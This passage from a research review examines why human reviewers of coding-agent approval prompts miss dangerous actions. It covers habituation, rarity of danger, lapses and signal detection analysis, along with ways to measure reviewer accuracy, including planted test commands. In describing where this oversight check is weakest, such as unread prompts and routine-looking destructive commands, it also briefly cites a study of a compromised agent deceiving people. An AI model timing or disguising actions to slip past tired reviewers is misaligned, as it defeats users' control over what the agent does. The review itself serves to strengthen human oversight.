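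The participants rarely knew that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Reviewers' stated confidence would therefore have been of little use to a guard. Time was a better indicator. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. But some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the defect, so the difference doesn't show that slower reviewers find more.

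Reviewers can fail this way even when they aren't tired. In the first round, when participants had done at most two of the main tasks before meeting the silent defect, they made extra checks in 33 of 36 cases but fixed only 10 defects. Similarly, a developer might read `rm -rf build`, remember that build directories are disposable, and approve the command. Listing the directory's contents could save the signing key, but only if the developer recognises the file.

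In the second round, participants fixed 18 of 35 silent defects (51%), up from 28% in the first. Between rounds, the experimenters had shown them the results of their first three solutions, and one participant said this suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". Practice may also have helped. The improvement shows that accuracy can also rise within a session, but it doesn't contradict the decline during sessions, because people who answer real approval prompts rarely get such feedback.

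The extra suspicion may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

### Higher catch rates when danger is common

People caught more in two experiments on approval decisions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each decided on 12 requests from an agent, six of which broke the user's instructions. For example, the agent might ask to send an approved recipient a file it had built from data the user wanted kept private. The 20 volunteers who saw a conventional prompt refused 54 of 120 unsafe requests (45%) and 10 of 120 harmless ones (8%). They could evidently tell the two apart to some extent, but Anthropic's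 figures don't show whether its testers could. Volunteers who saw more of the context caught more of the unsafe requests.

In Yan's experiment, the 34 people who decided on every action refused 142 of the 238 requests that went beyond the task.

| Experiment | What people had to catch | How common it was | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A clearly dangerous command | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
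| Dissanayake and colleagues | A silent defect in code | 2 of 6 tasks | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues | A request that broke the user's instructions (conventional prompt) | 6 of 12 requests | 45% |
| Yan | An action outside the task | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |

In the three smaller experiments, anyone paying attention would soon have learned to expect dangerous actions. Hossain's and Yan's participants also had nothing to do except decide, while Anthropic's testers had coding work to do, which is closer to normal use. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent's user has to pursue their own goal and oversee the agent at the same time. These differences may account for much of the gap, but the experiments also used different people, actions and prompts, so we can't tell from the table how much each difference contributed.

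The better figure to use for a guard depends partly on how many of the actions it escalates are dangerous. In the invented example from the first section, a guard with a threshold of 40 sent the reviewer 260 actions, of which 80 (31%) were dangerous. That share is not far from the conditions in Yan's experiment. But the example assumed that one action in ten was dangerous. If only one in 1,000 were, the same guard would escalate about 250 harmless actions for every dangerous one, and its reviewer's situation would be much more like that of Anthropic's testers. Hossain and colleagues warn that professional reviewers who rarely meet violations may behave differently from their volunteers.

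Two other experiments looked at how well people notice an agent going wrong. *Are You Sure?* (2026) tested whether a compromised agent could deceive 303 people, and found that many were susceptible. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) had 22 people watch recordings of an agent using websites with manipulative designs. Letting the recording play counted as approval, so a participant who stopped paying attention would have approved everything.

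Evidence about changes during a session is much scarcer. Hossain and colleagues included the order of the requests in their statistical model but don't report its effect. Yan used two orders, mainly to keep the actions outside the task from bunching at the end. Neither experiment was long enough to test Anthropic's figure for 50 or more prompts. Hossain's volunteers answered 12 after two practice trials, and none of Yan's participants answered more than 18.

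## Why does a reviewer's accuracy change over time?

No experiment has tested why people catch fewer dangerous actions after answering many approval prompts. Research on other repeated judgements suggests four explanations. The reviewer may be tired, may have stopped noticing a prompt that always looks the same (habituation), may have learned that danger is rare, or may be influenced by their last few decisions. Habituation and the rarity of danger fit approval prompts best. The largest field tests give little support to tiredness, the usual explanation.

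### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a developer has approved sixty harmless prompts this morning, and the agent now proposes `rm -rf build`, which would delete a directory containing the only signing key.

A tired reviewer has less effort to give to any task, including reviewing. A lunch break should help, but redesigning the prompt should make little difference.

Habituation is a weakening response to something a person has seen many times, and it can happen even when they are wide awake. A habituated reviewer fails to take in the sixty-first prompt because it looks like the previous sixty. Time away from prompts should help somewhat, and a prompt that looks different should help immediately.

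A reviewer may also have learned, correctly, that prompts rarely involve real danger, so she now needs strong signs of danger before she refuses. Seeing dangerous actions more often would change that belief, but a lunch break or a new prompt layout would not.

Finally, a reviewer's last few answers may influence her next one. After a run of approvals, she could be more inclined to approve again, or she could feel that a refusal is overdue. Either way, the effect should change quickly as her recent decisions change.

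| Explanation | After a break | If the prompt looks different | If danger becomes more frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Catch rate recovers | Little change | Little change |
| Habituation | Partial recovery | Catch rate recovers | Little change if the prompts still look alike |
| Rarity of danger | Little change | Little change | Catch rate recovers, with more false alarms |
| Preceding decisions | Influence fades | Little change | Depends on the latest run of answers |

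These predictions are simplified, since the causes can act together and a strange-looking prompt may make a tired reviewer more alert. The predictions still differ enough to help sort the evidence by cause.

### More tolerant, or worse at telling danger apart?

Signal detection theory separates two ways a catch rate can fall. It assumes that each action gives the reviewer an impression of danger, which we can treat as a number. Impressions of harmless actions follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Impressions of dangerous actions follow a bell curve with the same spread but a higher average. The distance between the two averages is d-prime (d′), which measures discrimination. The reviewer refuses any action whose impression exceeds a cut-off called the criterion.

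A catch rate can fall because the cut-off has moved up or because the two curves have moved closer together. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that the catch rate alone can't show which of these happened. For that, we also need the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(3%) is −1.88.

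In Anthropic's test, the catch rate fell from 17% to 5%. Assuming that testers refused 3% of harmless commands early in a session, their d′ was then −0.95 + 1.88 = 0.93. If they only became more tolerant, d′ stayed at 0.93 and their false-alarm rate fell to about 0.5%. If they only became worse at telling commands apart, their false-alarm rate stayed at 3% and d′ fell to 0.24.

A reviewer could also start approving some prompts without reading them, which psychologists call a lapse. If the testers left 71% of late prompts unread and judged the rest as before, they would catch 5% of dangerous commands and refuse 0.9% of harmless ones.

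| | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ from these rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 17% | 3% (assumed) | 0.93 |
| Late: greater tolerance only | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 |
| Late: poorer discrimination only | 5% | 3% | 0.24 |
| Late: 71% of prompts unread | 5% | 0.9% | 0.73 |

Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for its testers, so the published data fit all three late rows. The last row also shows that the formula can give a lower d′ for reviewers who discriminate as well as ever whenever they read.

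Watching one reviewer wouldn't answer the question quickly either. Over 50 harmless prompts, a reviewer with a 3% false-alarm rate refuses one or two on average, and a reviewer with a 0.5% rate usually refuses none.

Vigilance researchers say that someone who raises fewer alarms has become more "conservative". In an agent's reviewer, the same change means becoming more permissive.

### The clock test

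The oldest evidence comes from the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers missed more submarines the longer a patrol went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

Mackworth built a blank dial on which a pointer moved one step every second. Twelve times in 20 minutes it skipped a step, and the observer had to report the skip. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detections fell by about 10% after half an hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* describes three variations. Observers who took a 30-minute break after the first half hour recovered fully. Others received a telephone message after an hour urging them to try harder, and their detections rose sharply. Another group also watched a second display, on which an aircraft supposedly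 entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth told them in advance to expect more signals at that point, but this had no effect.

Tiredness could explain the recovery after a break, but it doesn't explain the effect of the telephone call so easily, since a short message can't have rested anyone. The call could have restored motivation or broken the monotony. Klein and Feltmate (2025) note in *The vigilance decrement*, their review of 75 years of this research, that Mackworth also found that telling observers how they were doing could reduce or remove the decline.

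Researchers have argued since the 1960s about whether observers lose discrimination over time or only shift their cut-off. Some early experiments found only a shift in the cut-off, while others, in which signals came faster, found a loss of discrimination. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues seemed to settle the question in favour of a real loss. Across 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies, it found an average effect size of 0.71, with discrimination falling in the great majority of conditions.

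Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) challenged that conclusion, noting that people in vigilance experiments raise almost no false alarms. A false-alarm rate that is already near zero can barely fall. An observer who becomes more reluctant to report anything therefore catches fewer targets while the false-alarm rate stays the same, which looks the same as a reduced ability to tell targets from non-targets.

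To test this, they asked people to respond whenever a word on the screen named a four-legged animal. For one group, some of the other words named animals without four legs, which made false alarms more likely. When the researchers grouped all the wrong words together, discrimination appeared to decline. When they compared the four-legged animals only with the animals without four legs, the decline disappeared but the shift in the cut-off remained.

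Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, replied that results from this unusual task could not overturn decades of findings. They also made the good point that very low false-alarm rates distort estimates of the cut-off as well as of d′, so the low rates are no reason to accept a change in one and dismiss a change in the other. And they cited physiological evidence for real exhaustion, such as slowing blood flow in the brain as a vigil goes on.

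Newer experiments avoid part of the problem by varying how obvious the signals are. An observer with a higher cut-off misses more faint signals but still catches the obvious ones, while an observer whose mind has wandered misses obvious ones too. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* applied this method to 356 people, who watched pairs of dots and reported when the gap between them was too wide. Over time their cut-offs rose, they lapsed more often, and they guessed less often that the gap was too wide. The analysis gave decisive evidence against a loss of discrimination, even though people had to make 40 judgements a minute and the researchers had chosen conditions that should have encouraged such a loss.

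An earlier experiment of this type found some loss of discrimination, which *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* attributes to a misspecified model. Klein and Feltmate accept that low false-alarm rates and lapses can make discrimination appear to decline when it hasn't, but they think it goes too far to rule out a real decline for all tasks. Recent evidence leans towards changed cut-offs and lapses rather than a loss of discrimination.

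Most of these tasks test visual perception, while an approval prompt tests whether someone understands a line of text. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, by Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, used a task closer to reading a prompt. Participants saw four three-digit numbers for a second and a half and judged whether the set came from a group with a higher or lower average. Between the first and last four-minute blocks, people lapsed more often, but their estimates also became less noisy. These changes partly cancelled out and had only modest effects on the answers. Results from earlier studies with symbols vary widely, and in one of them people improved with time when the rule was complicated.

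Lapses deserve more attention than they usually get in discussions of approval prompts. If Anthropic's planted commands were as obvious as the company says, a tester who read and understood one should have had an impression of danger well above any reasonable cut-off. A catch rate of 17% even early in the session suggests that most testers either didn't read the command or didn't understand it. The rate could then have fallen to 5% mainly because testers left more prompts unread.

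### When danger is rare

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered images made of overlapping, half-transparent photographs, like X-rays of suitcases. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. They also decided much faster that nothing was there when tools were rare. Some misses in such experiments happen because people press a key too hastily, and they can correct these mistakes if they are allowed to change their last answer.

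Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital breast-screening service's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 together. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary practice but 12% of the same cancers when half the cases had cancer, according to the report *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

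A reviewer's accuracy may depend on how rare each type of danger is, as well as how rare danger is overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study in which people playing a baggage-screening game looked for 78 kinds of forbidden item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. By analogy, a reviewer whose prompts often include risky package installations, but almost never an agent publishing a secret key, might catch the first and miss the second.

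When targets become rare, reviewers mostly raise their cut-off for flagging an item. The baggage-screening review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that catches and false alarms then tend to fall together. People also look at fewer objects before giving up.

The rarity of danger can help explain a decline during a session, even though danger is as rare at the first prompt as at the sixtieth, because the reviewer doesn't know at first how rare it is. People in vigilance experiments tend to start out expecting too many signals and to respond less often as they learn the true rate. According to Klein and Feltmate, the psychologist A. Craig analysed 30 published studies and found strong support for this as a major reason for the rising cut-off. Anthropic's testers were in a similar position. They knew that someone was evaluating them, so they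 may have started out suspicious, and then they saw one harmless command after another.

Signal detection theory shows how small the change in expectation needs to be. Let p be the share of prompts that the reviewer expects to be dangerous. To keep the total cost of errors as low as possible, the reviewer should refuse when

likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

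The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a dangerous action is to give that impression of danger than a harmless one. In the worked example, the cut-off starts at a ratio of 3.7 and rises to 7.1 if greater tolerance alone explains the fall to 5%. A reviewer who still weighs missed dangers against false alarms in the same way would make that change if they came to expect danger about half as often.

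The result depends on the reviewer being poor at telling dangerous actions from safe ones. A reviewer with a d′ of 3 and a 3% false-alarm rate catches 87% of dangerous actions, and the same change in expectation lowers that only to 82%. So the rarity of dangerous actions reduces detection most where prompts give the reviewer little information.

If reviewers miss dangers because they are rare, more frequent danger should restore the catch rate. In the laboratory it does, under some conditions. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in a later study, and only one made people catch more rare targets. That remedy was to insert short bursts in which targets were common and people were told whether they had answered correctly. It also raised false alarms, as a lower cut-off for reporting a target would.

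Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Levari, Gilbert, Wilson and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people dots that ranged from purple to blue. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call some purple dots blue. They did something similar when judging threatening faces and unethical research proposals. A reviewer whose idea of danger widened like this would refuse more harmless actions late in a session. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, examines the role of feedback in these opposite effects. Few users of coding agents get regular feedback on the actions they approve, so predicting which effect will occur is partly guesswork, though the falling catch rate suggests the low-prevalence effect.

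### Getting used to the prompt

The research closest to approval prompts is about security warnings on computers and phones. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues, 2018) followed people over days and weeks, while most earlier studies had used a single session.

In a laboratory experiment, participants looked at warnings on five consecutive days while a brain scanner and an eye tracker recorded their responses. Their attention fell as the warnings recurred, recovered partly overnight, and then fell again. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention much better than those that always looked the same.

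A three-week field experiment then tested how people responded to permission warnings when installing apps on their phones. Participants heeded the warnings less and less over time, but the decline was much smaller for those whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

As habituation predicts, a break restored part of the response, and changing the warning's appearance preserved more of it. Tiredness alone would not explain why the appearance mattered. Rarity would not explain it either, unless people took a new appearance as a sign of a new kind of risk.

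The experiments don't show how well reviewers would tell dangerous actions from harmless ones. A new design could make a developer read `rm -rf build` properly, or just make her warier of every prompt.

### The influence of the last decision

Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied asylum judges in the United States, loan officers in India and baseball umpires. In all three groups, people who had just decided one way were slightly less likely to decide the same way in the next case, for reasons unrelated to its merits. The judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to refuse asylum if they had granted it in the previous case.

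Chen and colleagues favor the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a streak must soon end, as the explanation. A judge who has just approved two applicants feels that the next is unlikely to deserve approval too. The effect was stronger after longer streaks, when cases came close together in time, among less experienced decision-makers, and where people had weaker incentives to be accurate. The researchers could not fully rule out a contrast effect, in which an ordinary case looks weak after a strong one.

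If the gambler's fallacy seen in asylum judges also affected an agent's reviewer, fifty approvals in a row would make a refusal more likely, so the catch rate should rise rather than fall. The effect may also be weaker here, because asylum judges grant and refuse many cases, while a reviewer who refuses 3% of prompts has no reason to feel that a refusal is due. Each approval could instead make the next one more automatic, but this would be hard to tell apart from habituation unless an experiment varied the answers and kept the number of prompts the same.

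### Do tired experts decide worse?

The most famous evidence that tired people make worse decisions comes from Israeli parole hearings. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges. The share of rulings that favoured the prisoner fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after a food break. The usual interpretation is that tired judges choose the easy default, which for them is to keep the prisoner in prison, whereas for the user of a coding agent it is to approve.

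*Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* (Weinshall-Margel and Shapard, 2011) found that the order of cases was not random. Judges tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. Those prisoners lose more often at any time of day. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they controlled for legal representation.

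*The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) used simulations to show that judges planning their time sensibly could produce much of the decline in favourable rulings. Favourable rulings take longer, so if a judge avoids starting a long case just before a break, the last cases in a session will be mostly quick refusals, even if the judge's accuracy never changes. Glöckner concluded that the original paper had overestimated the effect, but did not rule out a smaller one.

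Breast screening provides a much stronger test, because researchers could control the order of cases. In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, in batches. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial with 360 readers and almost 1.2 million women. In half the batches, both readers worked in the same order, so both were most tired when they reached the last cases. In the other half, they worked in opposite orders, so one reader was fresh for the cases the other read last. If accuracy fell during a batch, readers working in opposite orders should have found more cancers between them. The detection rates were 0.88% with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order, and the difference was not statistically significant.

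Taylor-Phillips and colleagues studied these readers again in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (2024). As a batch went on, the readers worked faster and raised fewer false alarms, with no significant change in the share of cancers they caught. In signal detection terms, their discrimination improved. The batches averaged only about thirty women, so the trial doesn't show what happens after hours without a pause. But the expected decline didn't appear even over thirty difficult decisions in a row, with cancer in fewer than one case in a hundred.

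The evidence is mixed on whether telephone nurses' decisions change as they tire. Allan, Johnston, Powell and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical decisions and time since rest break*, studied 150 nurses on a Scottish medical helpline. With each call since a nurse's last break, the odds of making the cautious choice to send the caller to another health professional the same day rose by 5.5%. Andersson, Lindberg, Tinghög and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, found no sign of decision fatigue in a much larger set of decisions from a Swedish helpline. They fixed their analysis in advance and used the way the service assigned calls to reduce the risk that later callers differed from earlier ones.

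The Swedish study deserves more weight because of its size and design, though it doesn't prove that nurses never tire. The Scottish result, if it is right, shows nurses becoming more cautious. The theory of decision fatigue predicts that people drift towards whichever answer takes the least effort or carries the least blame, which is a referral on a helpline but usually a click on "allow" on an approval prompt.

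### What carries over to approval prompts

Mackworth's observers had nothing to do but watch for signals, which were brief, as in most vigilance experiments. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* stresses that a medical image, by contrast, stays on the screen until the reader moves on. An approval prompt stays too, so a developer who looks away for ten seconds doesn't miss it. The strongest early evidence for lost discrimination came from tasks that presented an event at least every two and a half seconds and required observers to hold a standard in memory. Few people answer prompts at that pace for long, so the finding that observers become unable to see a signal probably doesn't apply to approval prompts. The rise in lapses probably does, since anyone can approve a prompt without reading it.

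Unlike the observers, the developer is doing other work, which every prompt interrupts. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people making routine decisions rely on fast, automatic thinking and don't easily switch to slow, deliberate thinking in the middle of a task. On this view, a developer absorbed in a bug may approve the second prompt of the day as carelessly as the sixtieth. That would lower the catch rate from the start, which may help explain why Anthropic's testers caught so little even early in a session.

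Interruptions also complicate the prediction about breaks. Habituation may fade a little between prompts, but a tired developer gets no rest because they are still working.

The research on rare targets fits the reviewer's situation well, because danger is uncommon, the reviewer sets the pace, and saying "nothing here" is quick and nearly always right. But participants in that research searched pictures, and a one-line command leaves little to search. The warnings in the security research were much like approval prompts, and participants, like reviewers, were trying to get something else done. Both effects grow with the number of harmless prompts a person has answered, so Anthropic's results can't separate them. Tiredness should depend more on hours worked. If developers who answer fifty prompts in an hour catch as few dangerous actions as those who answer fifty in a day, tiredness is unlikely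 to be the main cause.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a change that happens over months rather than within a session. People who delegate work to an agent get less practice at it and may lose the skill they need to judge the agent's actions. If this happens, sleep or a redesigned prompt would not reverse it. Their position paper relies mostly on studies of other kinds of automation and AI use, so the size of this effect for approval prompts is unknown.

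## How can a reviewer's accuracy be measured when the right answer is disputed?

There are two ways to measure a reviewer's accuracy. One is to show them actions that someone has already judged safe or dangerous. The other is to have several reviewers judge the same actions and use a statistical model to infer the right answers and each reviewer's errors together. The model needs no answer key, but it can't detect a mistake that all the reviewers share. Planted test actions can reveal shared mistakes, but one reviewer would have to judge about two hundred of them before a fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% would reliably stand out from chance.

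Scoring reviewers against one person's labels, such as Turan's, won't do, because they would lose points for every difference of opinion.

Agreement between reviewers doesn't measure their accuracy either. Two reviewers who approve everything always agree but catch no dangerous actions, and agreement can rise while both reviewers catch fewer of them. Suppose one action in ten is dangerous and two reviewers make errors independently. In the morning, each catches 60% of the dangerous actions and refuses 10% of the harmless ones, so they agree 79% of the time. By late afternoon, each catches 10% of the dangerous actions and refuses 1% of the harmless ones, so they agree 96% of the time.

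Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, falls from 0.18 to 0.04 in this example, so it would give some warning. But a high kappa doesn't establish accuracy. Passonneau and Carpenter point out in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that two people who always give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question agree perfectly, even after the correction for chance. They also describe a milder, real case in which people marking names in text tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names, which raised their agreement.

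### Estimating errors without an answer key

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each person's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. Dawid and Skene were working on patient records. Applied to approval prompts, their model gives each action a hidden true label, dangerous or harmless, and each reviewer an error table of how often they refuse dangerous actions and how often they refuse harmless ones. It assumes that reviewers' errors are independent once the true label is fixed.

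The method starts by guessing either the true labels or the error tables, since we know neither. It then alternates between filling in the tables by counting, as if the estimated labels were true, and using the tables to work out the probable labels.

Three invented reviewers, Ana, Ben and Cleo, all judge the same 1,200 actions, of which 200 are dangerous. Ana catches 90% of the dangerous actions, and Ben and Cleo catch 50% each. All three refuse 10% of the harmless ones. The method uses only the first two columns of this table as input, and the third column shows its output.

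| Who refused the action | Number of actions | Final estimate that it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 46 | 98% |
| Ana and Ben | 54 | 83% |
| Ana and Cleo | 54 | 83% |
| Ben and Cleo | 14 | 36% |
| Ana only | 126 | 36% |
| Ben only | 86 | 6% |
| Cleo only | 86 | 6% |
| Nobody | 734 | 0.7% |

1. Start with the majority vote. At least two people refused 168 of the actions, so count those as dangerous and the other 1,032 as harmless.
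2. Fill in the error tables as if that guess were right. Ana refused 154 of the 168, a catch rate of 92%. Ben and Cleo refused 114 each, or 68%.
3. Use the tables to work out how likely each action is to be dangerous. For the 14 that only Ben and Cleo refused, multiply the share of dangerous actions by the chance of each person's answer: 0.14 × 0.083 × 0.68 × 0.68 ≈ 0.0054. The same product for a harmless action is about 0.0052. So the probability of danger is 51%, barely more than even.
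4. Fill in the tables again, counting each of those 14 actions as 0.51 of a dangerous one, and do the same for the rest. Ben's estimated catch rate drops to 61%. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

Dawid and Skene describe the procedure as slow but sure. Here it converges to the true rates, 90% for Ana and 50% for the others, and overturns the majority on the 14 actions that Ben and Cleo refused. Ana's refusal alone counts exactly as much as Ben's and Cleo's together.

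We can now add fifty dangerous actions that look so routine that all three people approve them. A command like `make clean && make` could be one, since its text doesn't show what it deletes. Ana's real catch rate falls to 180 out of 250, or 72%. But the model now estimates it at 89%, because it has classified nearly all fifty as harmless. Adding more reviewers who miss the same actions would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

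The hidden label may also be misleading when people dispute what counts as dangerous, because it is whatever two-way split best explains the reviewers' answers. If most reviewers are lenient developers, the label may come close to "what lenient developers would refuse", and a compliance officer who refuses more will appear to raise many false alarms. The model has estimated how far her standard is from the group's, and only an argument about policy can establish which standard is right.

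There is also a practical obstacle, because a developer working alone answers prompts that nobody else sees. A team could later show a sample of logged prompts to other people, but those people would know less about the task than the developer did.

### Separating danger from strictness

The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, replaces the two labels with a scale. In its simplest form, for a reviewer who either refuses or approves,

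log(probability of refusing / probability of approving) = danger of the action − tolerance of the reviewer.

Tolerance is the opposite of strictness. If an action has a danger of 1, a reviewer with a tolerance of 0 refuses it 73% of the time, and one with a tolerance of 2 refuses it 27% of the time. The two disagree about it 61% of the time, and none of those disagreements counts as an error in the model.

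Each additional "facet" is another term in the model. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies the model to ratings of written summaries on a five-point scale, with one term for the quality being rated and another for each step up the scale. A version for agents could use a term for the type of action, such as deletion or network access.

*Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) explains that its model requires each person to be consistent, but not to agree with others, because people with different degrees of strictness should give different answers. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), "severity" means reluctance to call a comment hateful, so a "severe" rater corresponds to a lenient reviewer of agent actions.

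The model assumes that everyone ranks the actions in the same order and differs only in where they draw the line. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) makes a related assumption about safety ratings: nobody can measure an item's true severity directly, but greater severity shifts every rater's judgement in the same direction. A developer who fears deletions and a security officer who fears network access rank actions differently, so the model will keep mispredicting their answers. These errors are useful because they identify people whose disagreement is about more than strictness. Someone who approves half the prompts unread may also fit the model badly, since a single tolerance value can't explain why they stop some mild risks and let through glaring ones.

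This model also can't detect errors that all reviewers share. If all the reviewers became one unit more tolerant overnight, their answers would look the same as if every action had become one unit safer. Showing each reviewer the same actions in a different random order partly solves this problem. Some reviewers then see a given command early in a session and others see it late, so a shared decline in accuracy appears as a difference between early and late answers to the same commands. This method still can't detect an error that everyone makes from the first prompt.

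### When reviewers change

The models above give each reviewer one fixed set of error rates or one fixed tolerance. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that common versions of the Rasch model assume a rater's severity and consistency don't depend on the order of rating, which is the assumption a study of session decline is meant to test.

*A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy* (Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider, 2010) presents a method that allows annotators' accuracy to change over time. The method re-estimates each annotator's accuracy at every step and uses the estimates to choose whom to ask next. It uses a particle filter, which keeps many weighted guesses about a person's current accuracy and shifts weight towards those that best fit the latest answers. In the paper's tests, the method produced better labels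 than a majority vote of all annotators, and it tracked their true accuracy quite well without an answer key.

Because dangerous prompts are rare, a single accuracy figure would hide most changes in the performance of an agent's reviewer. A team would have to track the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately, and it could measure the catch rate only on dangerous prompts. The method also has to judge annotators against one another, so it could miss a decline they all share.

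Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, looked for this kind of change among markers of a 2002 Advanced Placement English literature exam, a test for American high-school students. Although the markers were trained and used a common marking scheme, some markers' accuracy changed significantly as the scoring went on, and others began to use the marking scale differently.

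Such tests can easily miss drift. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001), in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, tried Rasch-based tests on simulated markers with built-in drift. The tests were useful for several kinds of drift when the effects were at least moderate. But they detected practice and fatigue effects, the kinds that matter most here, more than half the time only when the change was very large. If a test like this finds no drift, that is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer is steady.

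*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) gives more recent evidence of drift, from image labelling. It identifies nine people in a public dataset whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session, though all nine had passed the dataset's attention checks. But the nine were picked out because their accuracy fell, and each gave only 200 answers. Someone who is steadily right 90% of the time would show a drop that large by chance in a little under 1% of sessions, so a thousand such people would produce several. The finding is better evidence that attention checks can miss a large drop in accuracy than it is of drift.

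Mou and colleagues' method tracks a person's recent right and wrong answers, so someone has to verify at least some of them. The method also gets data about a person only from the cases it sends them. They note that if a system stops sending someone cases, it can't detect that the person's accuracy has recovered. For approval prompts, verifying answers is the harder of these two problems, especially when the action was refused.

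Hidden repeats show a reviewer the same item twice, so they don't require a verified answer. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a writing habit in research papers, used them on two annotators, who kept their original label for 61 and 67 of 80 repeated items. Repeats measure occasion noise, which is one person's inconsistency with themselves, but not accuracy, because a reviewer who approves everything is perfectly consistent. Still, if a developer refuses `rm -rf build` at the tenth prompt and approves it at the ninetieth, with the same files in the directory, at least one of the two answers was wrong by her own standard.

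A reviewer's accuracy can improve as well as decline. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) cites research in which people became less consistent with themselves over time, and other research in which annotators grew more skilled as they worked. A model that allows only for decline will give inaccurate estimates for a reviewer who is learning.

### Planted test actions

A planted test action has a right answer that is settled before the reviewer sees the prompt. The practice is much older than coding agents. In airport screening, where it is called threat image projection, software inserts the image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag and notifies the screener afterwards that the threat was artificial. Exam boards mix responses that experts have already scored with unmarked ones. According to the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in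 Educational Assessment Scoring*, the boards use the results to decide whether to retrain markers, dismiss them or rescore their work.

To test a reviewer of an agent's commands, the software can display a dangerous command in place of a real one, as Anthropic did in its experiment. If the reviewer approves, the real command runs without anyone having read it, so the software should replace only commands that are plainly safe. If the reviewer refuses, the software can reveal the test and then show the real prompt.

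Reviewers can be tested mostly on actions whose right answer is not disputed. Nearly everyone would refuse to let an agent publish a company's secret keys, so a reviewer who approves it has missed something. But a high catch rate on such commands is weak evidence of accuracy on ambiguous ones, where real accidents often start. To test those, the same command, such as deleting a build directory, can be planted in two settings, one where the directory holds only temporary files and one where it holds the sole copy of a signing key. The prompt gives the reviewer a way to list the contents. People with very different attitudes to risk should still treat the two cases differently, so a reviewer who answers both alike either didn't check the contents or didn't understand them. The harmless cases also provide the false-alarm rate, which is needed to work out how much of a fall in the catch rate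 comes from greater tolerance of risk and how much from a poorer ability to tell harmful commands from harmless ones.

The number of tests needed is discouraging. Suppose we want an 80% chance of detecting a real change between two periods, and a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none. With catch rates p₁ and p₂ and their average p̄, the number of planted actions in each period is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

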